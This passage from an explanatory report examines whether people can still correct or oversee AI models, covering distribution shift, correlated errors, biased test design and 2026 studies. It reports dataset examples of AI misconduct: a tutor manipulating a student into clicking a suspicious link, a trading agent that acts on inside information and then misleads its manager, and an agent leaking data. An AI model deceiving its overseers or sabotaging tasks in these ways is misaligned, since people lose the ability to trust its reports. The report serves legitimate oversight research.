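The model performed very badly after the shift from handwritten digits to photographs of street numbers, but the ordinary router still sent the model so many cases that the total reward was less than half of what people earned alone. On the biomedical texts, the ordinary router did worse than the model alone. The detector prevented both failures, but only by sending every case to people. The researchers had set its sensitivity using a small set of outcomes, 150 for the texts. With outcomes from after the shift, a designer could also compare people with the model directly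 and reach the same decision without a detector.

Only the tests on biomedical texts involved real people. In the digit tests, the researchers simulated people who were equally accurate on both kinds of image, so the shift could harm only the model. The bail experiments suggest that this assumption is too generous, since people also found unfamiliar defendants harder to judge.

Gao and colleagues adjust the detector's sensitivity after deployment because the model may still do better than people on cases only slightly outside its training data. When the shift in the artificial data was small, the detector didn't improve results and may have made them slightly worse. Even when the shift was large, the model alone earned more than people did. A detector measures how unfamiliar a case is, which is a poor guide to who should decide unless a trial has shown that people do better on unfamiliar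 cases. On the COMPAS data, unaided people did not do better than the model on them.

Like other software that monitors only the inputs, the detector would probably miss the problem at the second hospital, because the scans there carry the same kind of marker as before.

### When people and the model make the same mistakes

If an organization knew exactly how a model's estimates related to the truth, it could benefit from any new information in them, but after a shift it usually doesn't know this. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines when a person can use a model's estimate and be certain of doing better on average than without it, knowing only that the estimate has some positive relation to the truth. The paper proves that the person can do this if their errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, by adjusting their own estimate slightly toward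 whatever is new in the model's.

When the errors are positively correlated, the person needs a stronger condition:

γ < δ · u

Here γ is the largest covariance that the person considers possible between the two partners' errors, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's estimate and the truth. The factor u is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's own calibrated estimates leave unexplained. For an expert whose estimates explain 80% of the variation, u is 0.2, so γ has to be less than a fifth of δ, while for a novice whose estimates explain 20%, γ has to be less than four fifths of δ. The better the person is at the task, the less shared error it takes to remove the guarantee. In that situation the model mainly helps people who are bad at the task, which the paper describes as a step toward automation.

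Shared errors seem to be common. The errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 were correlated at 0.96 on 181 questions about future events. In predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation between people and GPT-5-mini was 0.22. The 0.96 figure may not be typical, because both people and GPT-5 did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Their average squared errors were 0.51 and 0.45, while constant 50% answers would have scored 0.25 or less. If something about the questions or the scoring made both look wrong in the same direction, it would also have raised the correlation. The researchers tried to make the models' errors more independent by changing their instructions, but only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task produced a negative correlation. In that one, they told the model to predict the opposite of what typical forecasters would say.

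The relation between people's forecasts and the model's also varies by topic, so weights fitted on some topics may not suit another. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights fitted on other topics produced about six times the squared error of weights fitted on the same topic. An organization that moves a team to a new topic therefore needs some outcomes from that topic before it can decide how much weight to give the model.

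### Choosing an arrangement

An organization that leaves some cases to a model can detect a drop in accuracy by checking the outcomes of a random sample of them, including cases on which the model is confident. In the scan example, 20 confirmed diagnoses from the second hospital would almost certainly be enough. A model that was still 95% accurate would make five or more errors in 20 scans only about 0.3% of the time, while a model that was 50% accurate would do so more than 99% of the time. A court would notice such a problem much later because bail outcomes take months to arrive.

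None of these experiments compared all the arrangements on one task, so the table below combines their results with judgments about what each arrangement needs in order to work.

| Arrangement | Case volume | Stakes of each case | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides without the model until outcomes arrive | Low | High | Large, with no evidence yet of how well the model works |
| A person sees every prediction and decides | Low | High, or the law requires a person | A change that the person would hear about from outside the data |
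| The same, with descriptions of where the model is weak | Low | Medium to high | Little, because the descriptions come from past cases |
| People write rules for where the model may act | Very high | Low | A new setting whose cases people can read and judge beforehand |
| The model decides confident cases and people decide the rest | High | Low to medium | Slow, with enough outcomes to recalibrate the model |
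| A learned router assigns each case | High | Low to medium | Little |
| A router with a detector for unusual cases | High | Medium | Unusual inputs on which a trial has shown that people do better |

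## Testing whether the human contribution holds against current models

Most of the experiments on distribution shift paired people with small models, such as the linear model for bail and the classifier for Reddit comments. A large language model has learned from far more varied text, so fewer cases are unlike its training data, and it can reason about a case in words. People who could correct the older models may be less able to correct the new ones.

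Two studies from 2026 tested whether the human contribution holds against current models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used more questions and several newer models. The same researcher led both projects, so they are not fully independent. Both teams wanted to know whether people can help oversee AI systems, and neither set out to study distribution shift.

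### Tests built from a model's mistakes

Strong models make few mistakes on ordinary cases, so a designer may be tempted to build a test from cases that a model has already failed. The person then wins by construction. Suppose a person and a model each answer 70% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent:

| | All 1,000 questions | The 300 the model got wrong | The 300 the person got wrong |
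|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Person | 70% | 70% | 0% |

The person and the model are equally good, but either can score 70 points higher if the test designer keeps only the cases the other got wrong. The biography experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues had a mild version of this problem because it included extra cases that the model got wrong.

Testing a second model on the same 300 questions is only a partial remedy, because models tend to fail on the same questions. If two partners each have error rate e, and their errors have correlation φ, they both fail on a share of the questions equal to

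e² + φ · e(1 − e)

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models. With those values and an error rate of 30%, the second model would get 28% of the 300 questions right and the person 41%. The person would still score 13 points higher, although the person and both models are equally accurate on the full set.

The designer therefore needs fresh cases. The failures can suggest a type of case to collect, such as photographs of highways at night. The designer then keeps every new case collected, whether or not people or the model get it right. Testing a second model that wasn't used in the search can show whether other models share the weakness.

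Researchers can also favor people by choosing which tasks to include. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70% on a sample of 100 to 200 questions. High accuracy was the most common single reason for excluding a dataset. For example, the model scored 95.8% on a test of finding hidden backdoors in computer code, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers. The rule makes sense for a study of how to combine people and models, since both need room to improve, but it means the results describe tasks that are still hard for models.

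Xu and colleagues, by contrast, chose tasks partly on evidence that AI does much better than ordinary people on a large part of the dataset. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show how the human contribution changed, because a larger contribution in the second could come from the choice of tasks.

### What people added to GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources to test specialist knowledge, web research, the understanding of long documents, and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. About 420 online workers, who could use the internet, answered them. When combining answers, the researchers left out one set of 300 questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the rest to tune their methods and tested them on the remaining 952 questions.

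By majority vote, people got 49.9% of these right, compared with 68.9% for the model. People were right and the model wrong in 8.9% of cases (the opportunity). Given the 19-point gap in accuracy, the model must have been right and people wrong in about 28% (the risk). To match the model's accuracy, a rule for choosing between the two answers would have to pick the human one at a rate more than three times as high in the opportunity cases as in the risk cases.

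The best rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers in 952. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, barely above its 5% false-positive rate. They had planned for a larger effect, based on a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which combining people and a model raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated how sure it was. A rule could switch to the human answer when the model's confidence was low, or lower than the person's, but the rules kept the model's answer on about 93% to 99% of the questions.

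On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence couldn't be used to choose which answers to replace. These were also the tasks where people could contribute the most. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor tried to persuade a student to click a suspicious link, run hidden code or reveal an email address. People judged 83.3% of the conversations correctly, compared with 81.7% for the model. They tended to notice social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. This was the only one of the nine sources on which people did better than the model, and their lead was one conversation out of the 60 tested.

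The researchers next tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The average person's accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong (p = 0.213). Weighted by how often the model was right, these figures imply that the first group accounted for about two thirds of the 9.9-point overall gain. Participants also tended to stick with the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

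In another form of help, the model divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This helped with web research and long documents, but on the deception tasks it got all 17 test questions wrong. The smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people couldn't use their skill at judging that.

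### When people and models are about equally accurate

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Three people judged each question under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The group was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions (the opportunity), and the model was right and the group wrong on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 78.0%.

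Random guessing could produce a higher score than that 78.0%, so the score is a poor measure of how much people know. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip is right about half the time when the model is wrong. Paired with a model that is 65.3% accurate, coin flips would create an opportunity of 17.4%, more than the people did, and a perfect chooser would score 82.7%. Nobody could use that opportunity, because nothing distinguishes the coin's correct answers from its wrong ones. The ratio of risk to opportunity is more informative. It would be 1.9 for the coin and was 1.2 for the people.

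The same caution applies to the finding that people's errors overlap less with a model's errors than another model's do. A perfect chooser between the answers of people and one of the two main models would score 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for a perfect chooser between the two models. Useful human knowledge may explain part of the difference, but random slips also make people's errors less correlated with a model's, because they are unrelated to the model's mistakes.

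The researchers compared the same human answers with several models, which shows how much the human contribution depends on the model. The table gives accuracy on five of the tasks. The question sets differ by a few items between columns.

| Task | People | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 84.7% | 76.9% | 83.6% | 78.3% |
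| Which statements about a culture are true | 71.0% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Whether an AI agent is sabotaging its task | 61.0% | 63.8% | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 41.0% | 48.8% | 53.4% |

People beat Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on four of these tasks, Gemini on three and Sonnet on two. On one of those two, deceptive messages, people led Sonnet by 0.3 points but did no better than chance. The robot task is the strongest case for people. Among unsafe tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

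These human scores also come from groups of three. On the cultural questions, individuals averaged 60.2%, about 11 points below the group score. A court or hospital that has one person check each prediction should expect the lower figure.

### How assistance reduced corrections

Other groups of three answered the same questions with a model's help. In one condition, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

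| | Sonnet's suggestions | Gemini's division into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without help → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much less useful as a check on the model. With Sonnet's suggestions, the opportunity for people to correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On detailed plans for a household robot to do something unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

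The suggestions often included the right answer. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time for deceptive messages and 16% for preferred replies. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they were not copying its ranking. Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for its first choice.

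On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions. The method was supposed to direct people to the difficult parts, but they mostly reviewed answers the model had already written.

In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving inside information, then told its manager that it had considered the tip but had not acted on it directly. The dataset's label for the message is "not deceptive", because the message discloses the tip. All three people who judged it without help agreed with the label. Sonnet's suggestions favored "deceptive", and all three people who saw them gave that answer, although they were less confident than the unaided group.

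The comparison between conditions does not prove that the help caused these changes. The researchers ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people judged the 640 robot tasks without help, making about 175 judgments each, and 21 judged them with Sonnet's suggestions. A few unusually careful people in the group without help could account for part of the drop. Most of the margins of error reflect the large number of questions and do not account for the small number of people who answered them.

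The assistants were also weaker than the models used for comparison. On two datasets, the benchmark versions of Sonnet and Gemini could search the web, but the assistants could not. This may help explain why accuracy on a set of research questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

Still, the drop in corrections appeared with both kinds of help, and it fits older experiments in which explanations made people agree with a model whether it was right or wrong. The smaller study found no such drop, but it offered suggestions only on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. People may find it harder to reject a wrong answer when the model is confident.

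Shi and colleagues suggest that people could instead record their own answer before seeing the model's, or see the evidence a model has found without its verdict. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people relied on the model more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

### Choosing between the two answers

If people don't correct the model themselves, a program might pick the better of the person's answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each combination, they used the selection rule that did best on the test data, which gives the rules an advantage. The average result was still 0.3 points worse than always using the people or the model, whichever was more accurate on that dataset.

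That standard is hard to meet because an organization has to know in advance which partner is better at each task. Using Sonnet for everything gave 67.0% accuracy, and the best rule for choosing a partner raised that to 68.0%. Perfect choices would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured about a twelfth of the available gain.

Stated confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But low confidence shows only that the model may be wrong, and a rule for deferring to people also has to account for whether people are right. People were right in 33 of the 50 disagreements on cultural questions where Sonnet gave inconsistent answers, but in only 11 of 28 on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles.

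In these studies, the cultural questions come closest to testing whether people can correct a fairly recent model on unfamiliar data. The researchers tuned none of their selection rules on this dataset, and adding people's answers still raised Sonnet's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about 18 of 1,227 questions. The data may not have been new to Sonnet, though.

Even this gain may depend on a quirk of the dataset. Each question listed several statements and allowed more than one to be true, but in 93% of questions only one was. People won 96 of the 119 disagreements in which Sonnet marked several statements as true, but Sonnet won 133 of the 153 in which it marked just one. People may have gained by assuming that each question had a single answer. A program could apply the same assumption without human help, and the assumption would fail on questions where several answers are often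 true.

The researchers also tested whether knowledge of where people help carries over to new tasks. They wrote patterns from the earlier study, such as that people are good at spotting manipulation, into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which then decided from each question alone whether a person or the AI should answer it. The instructions improved accuracy by 4.6 points on deceptive messages but lowered it by 6.9 points on the cultural questions. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 1.1 points below that of the AI alone, which is not a significant difference.

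The results also show why a designer should compare the team with other models. On the research questions, adding people's answers raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, one of the largest gains in the study. Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, so switching to Gemini would have raised accuracy more than adding people did.

### A human lead that closed within months

Shi and colleagues used small or mid-sized models, none of which is among the strongest as of December 2026. Newer versions have replaced several of them. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores on reasoning tests, gives some idea of how far behind they are. On the ARC-AGI-3 test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a successor to the Sonnet model in the study, scored 72.4% in September 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%.

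ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure how well people and AI systems handle situations they have never seen. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26% at the benchmark's launch on March 25.

In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a game counted as solvable if at least two people, usually out of about ten, solved it. The designers removed or revised games that were too hard. The human score therefore does not mean that everyone could solve every game. On the 25 games with published results, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

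This is the selection problem in reverse, since the designers kept games that some people had passed. A game that each person has a 20% chance of solving would still pass a panel of ten about 62% of the time. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the comparison "basically p-hacking" because the rules guarantee high human scores. That is a fair objection to the 100% human score, but it doesn't explain why models began near zero or how quickly they improved.

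The scores also depend on how ARC Prize runs the test. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | 0.26% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
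| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixed the two setups. On the standard setup, the best OpenAI score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

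Which setup is fairer depends on the question. The standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms. But OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes that commercial developers adapt their software to each model's features. A hospital deciding whether its doctors can still improve on a model should test the model with the memory and tools it will have in practice, which is closer to the adapted setup.

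With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

On these games, the human lead disappeared in just over five months, at least in the adapted setup. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The result weakens the argument that people should be relied on because they reason better about new situations. People and models had the same information in the games, so the result has less bearing on cases where a person knows a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as that a court has started sending text reminders.

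### When to test again

Experiments with people are slow compared with these changes. Shi and colleagues collected their data in July and August 2026 and published in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6 in between. An organization that tests its team once a year could rely on an outdated result for most of that year.

The organization doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment each time the model changes. It can store the answers that people gave without help, run each new model on the same cases and recalculate the opportunity and risk. The stored answers remain usable as long as the cases and the people's skills stay much the same. Answers that people gave with a model's help are less reusable, because a new model offers different suggestions and may be more persuasive.

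The schedule below is a judgment based on the pace of change in 2026, and no study has tested it.

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a change to its tools or memory | The model alone on stored cases, compared with stored human answers |
| Every three months | The model and unaided people on a fresh random sample of recent cases |
| A new site, population or policy | The model and unaided people on cases from the new setting |
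| A new model that leaves a useful opportunity, or a new interface | A randomized comparison of people with and without the model's help |

Some of the stored cases should stay private. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini may have seen their public questions during training, so its score on them would overstate how well it does on new ones. Where outcomes take months to arrive, as in bail, the quarterly sample will always contain slightly older cases.

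Each round should report familiar and unfamiliar cases separately and track the following:

- **The model's error rate.** This is the upper limit on what people can add by choosing between its answers and their own. If a new model is wrong on 2% of cases, a perfect human check would gain 2 points.
- **Opportunity, risk and the ratio between them.**
- **Accuracy with and without help on cases the model gets wrong.** If help lowers this figure, the interface is suppressing corrections, even if overall accuracy rises.
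- **Accuracy gain over the current model and over the best alternative model.**
- **Time per case.** Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time did not consistently come with better accuracy.

The assisted and unaided conditions also have to match in group size and in how answers are processed. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the unaided groups initially had about seven judgments per research question because of some older data, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so help wrongly appeared harmful. On the cultural questions, a program that read the answers had discarded 25.8% of the unaided responses because of their formatting, but almost none from people who used Gemini's interface. This error produced most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help. The researchers corrected both problems before publishing.

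Measuring a small gain takes a large sample. If exactly one of the two, the team or the model, is right in a quarter of cases, measuring the gain to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 cases, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 2,400. Most organizations couldn't detect a gain of 0.4 points, like the one with GPT-5-mini. Even if combining the answers affected only 5% of cases, a test would need about 24,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small.

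Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct. Suppose 10% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, and a model is truly wrong on 3% of cases, independently of the labels. The model then appears wrong on 12.4% of cases, and in 78% of those the label is wrong. In one transcript from the study, a model warned that an AI agent was behaving suspiciously, and people seemed to have wrongly followed the warning. The researchers read the transcript and found that the agent had leaked data. Someone should check the case itself before counting a disagreement as a human correction.
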